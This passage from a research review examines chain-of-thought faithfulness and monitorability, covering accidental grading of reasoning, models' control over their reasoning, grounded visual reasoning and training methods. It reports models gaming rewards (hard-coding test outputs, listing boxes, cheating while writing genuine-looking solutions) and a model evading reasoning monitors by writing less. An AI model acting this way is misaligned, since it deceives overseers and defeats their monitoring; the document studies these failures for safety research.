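The two sides have partly different concerns, since one wants to correct arithmetic errors and the other worries that bad plans will become harder to detect. A developer could reasonably grade a maths model's arithmetic and leave an autonomous agent's reasoning ungraded. But either kind of grading applies only to the written text, so a model can raise its score by reasoning differently and writing that down, or by changing only what it writes. The score doesn't show which happened. PROF and VeriGate reduce the influence of the scorer's mistakes, but they don't solve this problem, because step scores still help decide which chains the model learns to write.

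OpenAI's policy is not to put optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. After investigating, it concluded that this probably had little effect on how informative the chains were. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic made similar mistakes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which adds that Anthropic relies little on readable chains of thought in its own risk assessment.

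Leaving the chain of thought ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will be informative either. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' two maze settings, reinforcement learning on answers alone nearly halved the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace. Parts of training that don't look like grading can also put pressure on the chain. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment. One run had a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself. By the end of that run, the chains of thought didn't match what the model did, while those in the other run did. Two runs aren't enough to show that the penalty caused the mismatch, but it is a plausible cause, since the penalty usually applies to every token and an earlier version of the model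 would rarely have written that it was about to cheat.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that direct pressure on the chain of thought did not cause this. If so, a developer can follow a policy of avoiding such pressure and still lose much of its ability to detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought.

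### How well models can control what they write

An ungraded chain of thought would also be less useful if the model could reshape it at will. Researchers call this ability controllability and measure it by how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning. For example, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) asked models to think about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with such instructions only 5% of the time. The paper also tested instructions to write in lowercase or to add a given word to every sentence.

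In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the current frontier models in a study of more than 13,000 tasks followed instructions about their chains of thought 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* adds that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, and that models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed in its chain of thought that it had used the word and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four points.

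Testing whether a model follows instructions about its chain of thought is only a proxy for testing whether it hides something unprompted. A low controllability score also doesn't protect against a badly chosen reward, because training changes what the model writes even if the model couldn't have made that change on request. OpenAI likewise notes that direct pressure on chains of thought could reduce their value even if controllability stayed low.

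The scores later rose. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

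OpenAI concludes in Astra's system card that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade them. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be possible mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

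OpenAI's two 2026 studies found different effects of reinforcement learning on controllability. In the March study, the controllability of an open model with 7 billion parameters fell to less than a tenth of its starting value during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Both results may be right, since the effect could depend on the tasks, the model and the length of its reasoning. The March study found that longer reasoning lowers controllability, and reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes reasoning longer. But given the November result and Astra's score, it is unsafe to assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

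The effect of grading is just as unclear. In an online discussion of the March study, a member of Chen and McCarthy's team guessed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so high because its developers put pressure on its chain of thought, and that newer Claude models scored lower because they had more reinforcement learning and no such pressure. GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't fit this guess very well, because it scored only 0.3% even though OpenAI had accidentally graded some of its chains. However, it was tested on chains of about 10,000 characters, where control is harder.

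Pachocki and colleagues also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. This ability improved with some architecture changes and as the underlying models got better at predicting text. Models that are better at this need their written steps less. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, but they call both of their measures imperfect proxies. According to Inc. Russia, one reason for that caution is that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor.

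## Labelled image regions and executed tool calls in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Many recent ones also identify regions of the image as they reason. For example, a step may place the dog at [120, 80, 220, 180], the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners of a box. People can draw the correct box, so developers can label such a step much as Subramanian and colleagues labelled the outputs of `find` and `filter`. But their simplest `count` module received only the probabilities from earlier modules, whereas a vision-language model still has access to the whole image when it writes its answer.

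### Training on annotated boxes

For *Visual CoT*, Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) collected 438,000 questions about photographs, charts and documents, each with an answer and a box around the image region relevant to the answer. The model they trained on these questions, VisCoT, first writes the coordinates of a box. Software cuts that region out of the image, and the model then answers from both the crop and the whole image. During training, the crop comes from the annotated box, so the model learns to answer from correct crops.

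Only 37% of the boxes VisCoT predicted reached an overlap ratio of 0.5 with the annotated ones, but the crops still helped. Shao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the crop and had ChatGPT score the answers from 0 to 1.

| Crop | Average of 12 datasets | Scanned documents (DocVQA) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.170 | 0.534 |
| Random region | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.683 |
| Centre of the image | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.609 |
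| VisCoT's own box | 0.550 | 0.355 | 0.556 |
| Annotated box | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.577 |

Replacing the crop is an intervention test, and the averages show that VisCoT's answers depended on what the crop contained. The score for annotated boxes is slightly inflated because, on documents, the labelling software drew the box around the words that match the answer, so the crop nearly revealed it. On bird photographs, VisCoT answered better with a random crop than with the annotated one, so the labelled region isn't always the most useful.

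### Rewarding overlap with a box

Newer methods let the model write its own reasoning and reward it for naming the right regions. They score the regions it names with the same overlap ratio as the module networks (shared area divided by total area covered), usually called intersection over union (IoU).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, used it to train TreeVGR, a model with 7 billion parameters. A response earns 1 for the right answer, 1 for the right format and up to 1 for its boxes. If annotators drew M boxes bₖ and the model wrote N boxes b̂ᵢ, the box reward is the average of two terms:

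recall = (1/M) Σₖ maxᵢ IoU(b̂ᵢ, bₖ)

precision = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ IoU(b̂ᵢ, bₖ)

Suppose the question is whether a dog is to the left of a ball. The annotated box for the dog measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The model's box for the ball has an IoU of 0.50, and a third box, on a bush, overlaps no annotated box. Recall is (0.67 + 0.50)/2 = 0.58, precision is (0.67 + 0.50 + 0)/3 = 0.39, and the box reward is their average, 0.49. The right answer in the right format adds 2, for a total of 2.49. Without the box on the bush, the total would be 2.58.

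The researchers tested the parts of this reward on TreeBench, their own set of 405 difficult questions about objects that fill 3% of the image on average. Every model in the table first learned to write boxes by imitation.

| Reward after imitation | Correct answers | Average box overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.0% | 23.4 |
| Answer and format | 38.0% | 27.2 |
| Answer, format, recall and precision | 50.4% | 44.0 |
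| Answer, format and precision | 45.4% | 20.6 |
| Answer, format and recall | 0.0% | 78.3 |

When rewarded for recall alone, the model hacked the reward by listing box after box and never answered. The full reward improved the boxes, and the model answered about 50 more questions correctly than it did with the reward without boxes.

The run with precision alone complicates this result because it produced well over half of the gain in answers, even though its boxes scored worse than those of the model with no box reward. The overlap score evidently doesn't penalise surplus boxes, so it may undervalue a model that marks one of two objects precisely.

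TreeVGR never receives a cropped image. It writes its boxes as coordinates in the text, and the reward adds a score for the boxes to a score for the answer without checking whether the boxes led to the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues show that the annotated regions matter for answering the questions. When they covered the annotated objects, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 54.8% to 33.8%. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct coordinates as text, its accuracy rose from 54.1% to 61.0%. But neither test changes the boxes that TreeVGR writes, so neither shows that its answers depend on them.

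Comparing right and wrong answers also can't show whether a model uses the boxes it writes. In *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026), one model's boxes had an average overlap of 60.0 when its answer was right and 38.3 when it was wrong. Large, clearly visible objects are easier both to locate and to answer questions about, which would produce this difference even if the model ignored its boxes.

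Later work has found smaller gains from box rewards. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), training a model that already wrote boxes with an added box reward raised average accuracy slightly on all six benchmarks (on one of them from 66.8% to 68.1%). A similar reward for pointing at objects brought no clear benefit. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) applies an overlap reward to document pages and lets developers set its weight relative to the answer. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) makes correct boxes a constraint on training instead of another term in the reward, which should make it harder for a model to compensate for bad boxes with right answers.

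### Replacing crops and corrupting text

DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner are open models that learned to request image crops through reinforcement learning, with no reward for choosing the right region. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the models' answers depend on the crops. In one test, they kept the reasoning text and replaced each crop with another part of the image whose IoU with the original crop was below a low threshold, such as 0.1. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text.

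The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on V*, a set of questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs. The last column shows how often GPT-4o could answer the question from the crops alone.

| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text | Crops sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 | 59% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 | 41% |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | −3.7 | −17.8 | 76% |

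For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, the effect of wrong crops is too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing it with the effect of mistakes inserted into the text isn't quite fair, because an inserted mistake can directly state a wrong conclusion, while a wrong crop only removes support for the right one. When a model makes several crops, the unchanged text may also describe what an earlier crop showed.

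Liu and colleagues trained their own model to choose better crops without using annotated boxes. During training, a second model tries to answer the question from the crops alone. If it succeeds, the first model's response gets an extra reward, which is larger for smaller crops. When the reward didn't favor small crops, the first model learned to request huge ones, sometimes the entire image.

This training produced crops that were sufficient far more often than Pixel-Reasoner's, but wrong crops still lowered the V* score by only 3.7 points. On HR-Bench, which has larger images, they lowered it by less than 2 points, and the average effects were not statistically significant. The model had learned to select much better evidence, but its answers became only slightly more dependent on it.

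In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly. GPT-4o judged that the crops contained an object from the question in 57% of these cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. Hou and colleagues call this the rate of faithful tool use, but it doesn't measure whether the answer depended on the crop. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that DeepEyes would usually have given the same answer with an irrelevant crop.

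Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced the crops with random parts of the same image while the models were still working. Everything a model wrote afterwards could therefore respond to the wrong crop, which removes the problem of leftover descriptions. The table shows accuracy on V* for five of their six models.

| Model | No crops allowed | Requested crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
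|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did equally well with its own crops, random crops and no crops, so it could evidently answer these questions from the whole image. Mini-o3's fall to 23.6% with random crops is harder to interpret. Missing information can't explain it, because Mini-o3 answered 82.3% of the questions without any crops and still had the whole image in the random-crop test. In their written reasoning, Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often identified the crop as the wrong one and requested another, until they reached the limit. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it stayed well below normal. Their behaviour clearly depends on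 the crops, though the size of the drop mostly reflects how badly wrong crops disrupt them.

A finer test avoids this disruption by examining one crop at a time. Wang, Peng and colleagues measured the lead of the correct option, which is its probability minus that of the strongest wrong option. They compared how much this lead grew after the real crop and after a random one:

- For DeepEyes, it grew by 0.41 after the real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. Most of the added confidence came from making the call, whatever the crop showed.
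- For Qwen3-VL-8B, it grew by 0.20 after the real crop and not at all after a random one, so the content of the crop made the difference.

Even Qwen3-VL-8B often requested crops it didn't need, since the lead already exceeded 0.95 in 64% of its calls. The researchers sorted the runs by whether a crop had helped and whether the model had then stopped at a sensible point. About 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs met both conditions, and these runs account for nearly all of its gain from crops. In 71%, the model was already confident or no crop raised the lead. The researchers call this group "calling without looking", which is slightly too harsh, because in some of these runs a misleading crop did influence the answer by making it worse.

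They suspect that the cause is training on answers alone, since the model gets the same reward whether or not it uses the crop. They haven't tested this with matched training runs. Rewarding the model for requesting the correct region wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the model could request that region and still answer from the whole image.

### When the whole image is not enough

On V*, these models can answer more than 80% of the questions without a crop. *VisualNeedle* (2026) uses more crowded scenes, and crops matter much more there. Replacing every crop with a black image lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 31.2% to 8.3%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 56.0% to 12.0%. Blurred crops lowered accuracy nearly as much, so the unfamiliarity of black images wasn't the main cause of the drop.

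With random crops, the models scored 23.7% and 25.7%, more than they did without tools. Random crops recovered two thirds of what GPT-5.4 lost with black crops, so close-up views of other parts of the picture provided much of the benefit. Gemini depended more on the particular region it requested. The contrast with V* resembles the results on word problems, where written steps made little difference until the problems became too long to solve without them.

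A crop can help even when it contains no new detail. Software usually shrinks a large image before a model processes it. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) examined questions that models got wrong from the whole image but right after a zoom. Enlarging the shrunken pixels that the model had already received corrected 47% to 73% of these errors, while reusing the model's stored representation of the region corrected only 4% to 19%. In many of these cases, the shrunken image already contained the answer, but the model couldn't extract it until it processed the region again at a larger size.

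### Programs that compute the answer

Developers can also make the answer depend on a step by having a computer execute it. In VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model turns a question about an image into a program that calls vision tools, and running the program produces the answer. Lyu and colleagues (2023) divide the work similarly in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic puzzle into a formal language, and a solver derives the answer by fixed rules.

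This design makes the answer depend on the program. If someone changes "black" to "brown" in a program that counts black dogs, the computer counts brown dogs. *Logic-LM* guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct, but the solver's answer depends on the translation even when the translation is wrong, and a reader can follow the derivation to the mistake. The guarantee of dependence has a small gap at the end, where a language model may put the solver's result back into words.

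Executing a program doesn't show why the model wrote it. For the claim that all the dogs are black, the module network's program counted all the dogs and the black ones and compared the two numbers. If the image shows two dogs and only one is black, a model with access to the image could instead write `equal(2, 1)`. This program also returns False, and the answer depends on it completely, but it doesn't reveal how the model arrived at the two numbers. A model could also compute an answer first and then write a program that produces it. The bypass would then occur between the question and the program, where executing the code can't detect it.

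Execution also does not make the inputs true. If `find[dogs]` in the module network's program returns only the black dog, the program wrongly answers True. The trace shows how this error led to the wrong answer, and correcting the output of `find` would correct the answer. But vision tools are often neural networks, so their outputs need the same checks as a module's. Formal solvers avoid this problem because their rules are exact, though *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) notes that language models can still make mistakes when they translate a problem for the solver.

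The guarantee disappears if the model reads a program's result and then writes the answer itself, as Hou and colleagues' model CodeV does. CodeV writes Python code to crop or rotate an image, the code runs, and the model continues from the result. In training, a judge model sees the question and each result, and rewards results that contain useful evidence. Hou and colleagues report that CodeV's crops showed the right object much more often than those of earlier models, with no loss of accuracy. The judge's score is the same whether or not CodeV uses the evidence afterwards.

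Thyme also writes and runs code, but its accuracy barely depended on what that code returned, even though the computer had executed every call. When Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced the results with random crops, Thyme's accuracy on V* fell only from 83.2% to 82.2%, and it rose by about a point on two of the other four benchmarks. These averages include any questions on which Thyme requested no crop, and gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others.

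## Training the answer to depend on the stated steps

A model can write correct steps, mark the right regions and run its code, yet still reach its answer without relying on them. Some training methods address this directly by lowering the loss or raising the reward when the answer follows from what the model wrote.

### How often models mention a hint

The usual baseline for such methods is how often models mention a planted hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time.

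Newer studies mostly report higher rates of acknowledging hints. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and had four language models judge the chains in which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answer text. The studies used different questions, hints and judges, so the rise from 39% doesn't establish a trend. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which covers a wider range of tests, concludes that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

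Training on answers alone might make them depend more on the stated steps, since, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, such training in effect searches for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds gains in monitorability from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but the gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard. They also often came with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an output, but one would expect it to increase if the training had made answers depend more on the steps.

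In one experiment, Jia and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems without hints, and tested it with wrong hints during training. When the model followed a hint, it mentioned the hint less and less often as training went on. Outcome supervision is therefore an unreliable way to get a model to state what influenced its answer.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

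A more direct approach is to make an intervention test part of the training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their version interchange intervention training. It requires a program that solves the task, and a decision about which of the network's neurons should hold each of the program's intermediate values. Training then works as follows:

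1. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source.
2. It processes the base again, but with the chosen neurons set to the values they had for the source.
3. The program runs on the base with the matching intermediate value taken from the source.
4. The loss trains the network to give the program's output.

If the base is the earlier picture of two dogs, only one of them black, the program compares two with one and returns False. If the count of all dogs is instead taken from a source picture with one dog, the program compares one with one, so the network should now answer True.

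Geiger and colleagues work through a smaller case, in which the network has to output True only if both its inputs are true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The first neuron should hold the first input and the second neuron the second input, but the weights mix them slightly:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. Two true inputs give 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, and every other combination gives a negative number, so the network is always right. If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and h₁ is taken from the source, the network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.50 from the base, gets −0.05 and outputs False. The program takes "true" from both the source and the base, so the output should have been True.

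The cause is leakage: each neuron carries a little of the other input, and the network's output rises above zero only when both small amounts are present. One training update on this swap raises the parameters 0.45 and 0.50 to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changes the others. The same swap now gives 0.13. The leakage remains, but the answer no longer depends on it, and the share of the 32 possible swaps with the right output rises from 81.25% to 100%.

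The full loss covers pairs of a base b and a source s:

Σ Loss( program on b with its value from s, network on b with its neurons from s )

If this loss is zero for every pair, changing the neurons affects the network's output in the same way that changing the value affects the program's output. This guarantees that the network's output depends on those neurons, which no loss on labels can guarantee.

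One experiment compares swaps with labels. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer (top right for 0 to 3, bottom left for 4 to 6, bottom right for 7 to 9). The training images leave out certain digits in each of those three positions, and the test images include them. All the networks in the table answered more than 99% of the training images correctly.

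| Training | Correct answers on test images | Swaps with the right output on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Labels on the four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| New images made by exchanging quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same swaps, with labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Labels alone made no difference to either score. However, the researchers applied them to the predictions of small extra classifiers, as in Chen and colleagues' module network, so the result may not hold for labels on a value that the next module receives. The swaps worked only when the researchers moved values between positions, which put digits where they never appeared in the training set. Exchanging quadrants of the images also put digits in new positions and worked nearly as well, so much of the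 gain may come from filling gaps in the data.

A second experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. The researchers trained BERT to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Extra training examples produced perfect answers, but the swaps rarely had the intended effect. With interchange training on one of the middle or later layers, both answer accuracy and the success rate of the swaps came close to 100%. More data can therefore correct a network's answers without making them depend on the intended value. In a third task, following commands in a grid, training with both labels and swaps worked best on all four kinds of new command.

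The method requires someone to write the correct program and choose the neurons before training. In the digit task, neurons close to the output did not work. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) used swaps to teach language models how words are spelled, a task with an equally clear right answer. For most open-ended questions, nobody could write the program.

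### Training on altered steps

A chain of thought is easier to intervene on than a set of neurons because anyone can rewrite it. *Making Reasoning Matter* measured how strongly answers depend on written steps, and also trained models on altered steps so that their answers would follow the altered steps.

The modular arithmetic task shows why this works where imitation fails. The usual example goes from 2 × 9 − 19 to 18 − 19 and then to 96. An altered example would keep the prompt but change the step to 40 − 19 and the target to 21. Suppose half the examples for this prompt are altered. A skip-step model gives the same probabilities whatever the step is, so it does best by giving 96 and 21 a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A stepwise model can reach zero loss, whereas the two models had equal loss when all the chains were consistent.

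The drawback is that the model also learns to follow its own mistakes. In the triangle example, a model that ignores its wrong hypotenuse still gets the right perimeter. If its answer depended fully on that step, the trace would be more faithful but the answer would be wrong. Training a model to follow every altered step could also discourage it from noticing and correcting errors, which is one of the main benefits of long reasoning. It is therefore safest to make the answer depend on the steps when the steps are already reliable, and step labels can help make them so.

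Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, change the question instead of the steps. They reward a chain of thought if it lets a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Suppose a model picks option A because the prompt says a professor favours it. If its chain mentions the professor, the simulator can predict that the answer will change when the professor favours B. If the chain gives only scientific reasons, the simulator will predict A again. This method targets completeness more than dependence, because a chain written after the model had settled on its answer could still earn the full reward if it named the real cause.

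### Closing the direct route from the prompt

In a transformer, the tokens of the answer can read the prompt directly. Jia and colleagues want the information to pass from the prompt P through the chain C to the answer A instead, and they set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
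- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Their main measures of the last two use gradients, which show how strongly a small change to each token's representation would affect the loss on the answer. If these effects add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the chain and 1 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the chain's is 0.7. Training should lower the prompt's share and raise the chain's.

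The researchers tried four changes to GRPO. In each, the model writes its solutions and earns its rewards as usual, and only the update to its weights differs:

- The update mask prevents answer tokens from reading the prompt while the update is computed.
- The gradient mask lets them read it but stops the update from strengthening those connections.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens of the chain contribute directly to the update.
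- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt, in the direction that does most harm, so that relying on it becomes less rewarding.

They tested all four changes on arithmetic problems with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each prompt included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the guess and rarely mentioned it. With each of the four changes, it mentioned the guess much more often. Most runs ended near 75% accuracy, which the model could reach by copying the guess, but the model trained with CoT Gradient got substantially more answers right when the guess was wrong.

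A mention alone could be decoration, so the researchers also changed the guess, either in the prompt or in the chain, and measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities. They combined the two shifts as

(shift from the chain − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the chain + shift from the prompt)

Shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.5. In ordinary training, the score fell further and further below zero, which means the guess in the prompt mattered more. The score stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks, but FACT was less consistent. These results are the paper's best evidence that the answer depends on the chain, because they come from changing the chain and not just reading it.

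The second task was to repair faulty code, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Under every training method, the smaller model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Ordinary training and the gradient mask almost never produced a chain that showed the table. The other three methods did so much more often, CoT Gradient most consistently.

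These chains provide limited disclosure, though. In Jia and colleagues' printed example, the chains from the three successful methods describe faults in the code, introduce a corrected version and then write out the table. A developer who reads the code will notice the trick, but the prose describes it as a repair. Dependence is also easy to achieve when the chain already contains the finished code, because the model only has to copy it. The same problem arises when a chain of thought ends by stating the answer.

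The evidence for these measures is thin. The researchers tested them by checking whether they ranked Qwen3-8B above DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, since Qwen acknowledged hints more often. The gradient measures did, but when the researchers blocked the answer's access to the chain, Qwen's answers changed less than DeepSeek's. They conclude that the blocking measure is biased. However, Qwen may depend on its chain less even though it mentions hints more often, since these are different properties. Two models aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

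### Rewards for entailment and for stopping early

Some similar-sounding rewards measure other properties, such as entailment (whether the answer follows from the stated evidence), rather than whether the answer depends on the stated steps. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer from a set of documents and cite them. A correct statement scores 0.5, and its citation adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on whether the cited documents support the statement. On a combined score for correct answers, citations and refusals, models that reason before answering gained 11.5 points on average, compared with 7.0 for models that don't. The effect on accuracy was uneven. For one 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning, the score for correct answers on one dataset fell from 62.5 to 51.3.

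This reward checks the content of the answer but only the format of the reasoning. A reward for reasoning that entails the answer would come closer, but it would still depend only on the text, as a process reward model's score does.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, target reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. Their method, ProFIL, has four stages:

1. They cut chains from the original model off after each step and ask for the answer. Every step after the first point at which the model answers correctly counts as padding.
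2. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise padding. Then they freeze it.
3. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model reads each new chain, and the probe scores the steps.
4. If the average score reaches a threshold, the chain gets no reward and the model does not learn from it.

If a chain has ten steps and the correct answer is first available after the fourth, the last six steps are padding. The researchers tested ProFIL on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek R1. In the table, which compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO, "Padding" is the share of chains that the probe flagged. For tool use, it is the average share of planning blocks flagged in a chain.

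| Task | Padding, GRPO | Padding, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper reports reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction was from three flagged chains in 500 to none. Only the programming result is both large and clear. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 73% of ProFIL's programming chains as faithful, compared with 49% for ordinary training. Shorter chains don't explain the improvement, because a length penalty raised the padding rate to 37.4%. ProFIL's programming accuracy was higher than ordinary training's at the best point during training (37% against 30%) but slightly lower at the end, as the table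 shows.

Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether the visible steps entail the answer or caused it. ProFIL removes steps the model doesn't need, but that doesn't by itself make the answer depend on the remaining steps. If a model can answer after its first line, the filter treats the rest of a correct derivation as padding, even though a reader may need it to check the answer.

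### Rewarding chains that make a difference

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the mutual information between the chain and the output, which is how much the chain adds to what the prompt already reveals about the output. GRPO samples several chains for each prompt (16 here), so they can estimate it for each chain by comparing it with the others:

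log π(o | z, x) − log [ average over all 16 chains zₖ of π(o | zₖ, x) ]

Here π is the model, x is the prompt, z is the chain and o is the output that followed it. If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other fifteen, the average is 0.15 and the estimate is ln(0.9/0.15) ≈ 1.8. For a skip-step model, the output has the same probability after every chain, so the estimate is zero. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output, cap it and add it to the task reward.

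Unlike a process reward model's score, this reward directly favours dependence on the chain. But if all sixteen chains lead to the same answer, the estimate is close to zero even when the model used every one of them. The reward therefore has the most effect on prompts where the model's outputs vary.

In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on hard maths problems with a deliberately flawed reward that gave full credit for any negative answer. The researchers also rewarded the model when a monitor found no signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to write a genuine-looking solution and then give a negative number. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward, the model cheated less and its chains became more transparent. This result is encouraging in the dispute over grading chains of thought because one kind of pressure on the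 chain counteracted the damage from another. Anwar and colleagues also report that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the chain.

### When the answer depends on something readers can't see

Mutual information between chain and output is necessary for a monitor to learn anything from the chain, but it isn't sufficient. Anwar and colleagues prove this by splitting it into two parts. Let Y be the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats:

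I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is information about cheating, and the second is everything else the chain reveals about the output. Training can raise the total by raising only the second term. The researchers note that a justification written after the fact, or a chain that quotes the output, can have high mutual information. In principle, the reward could teach a model to write its whole output twice, though they didn't observe this.

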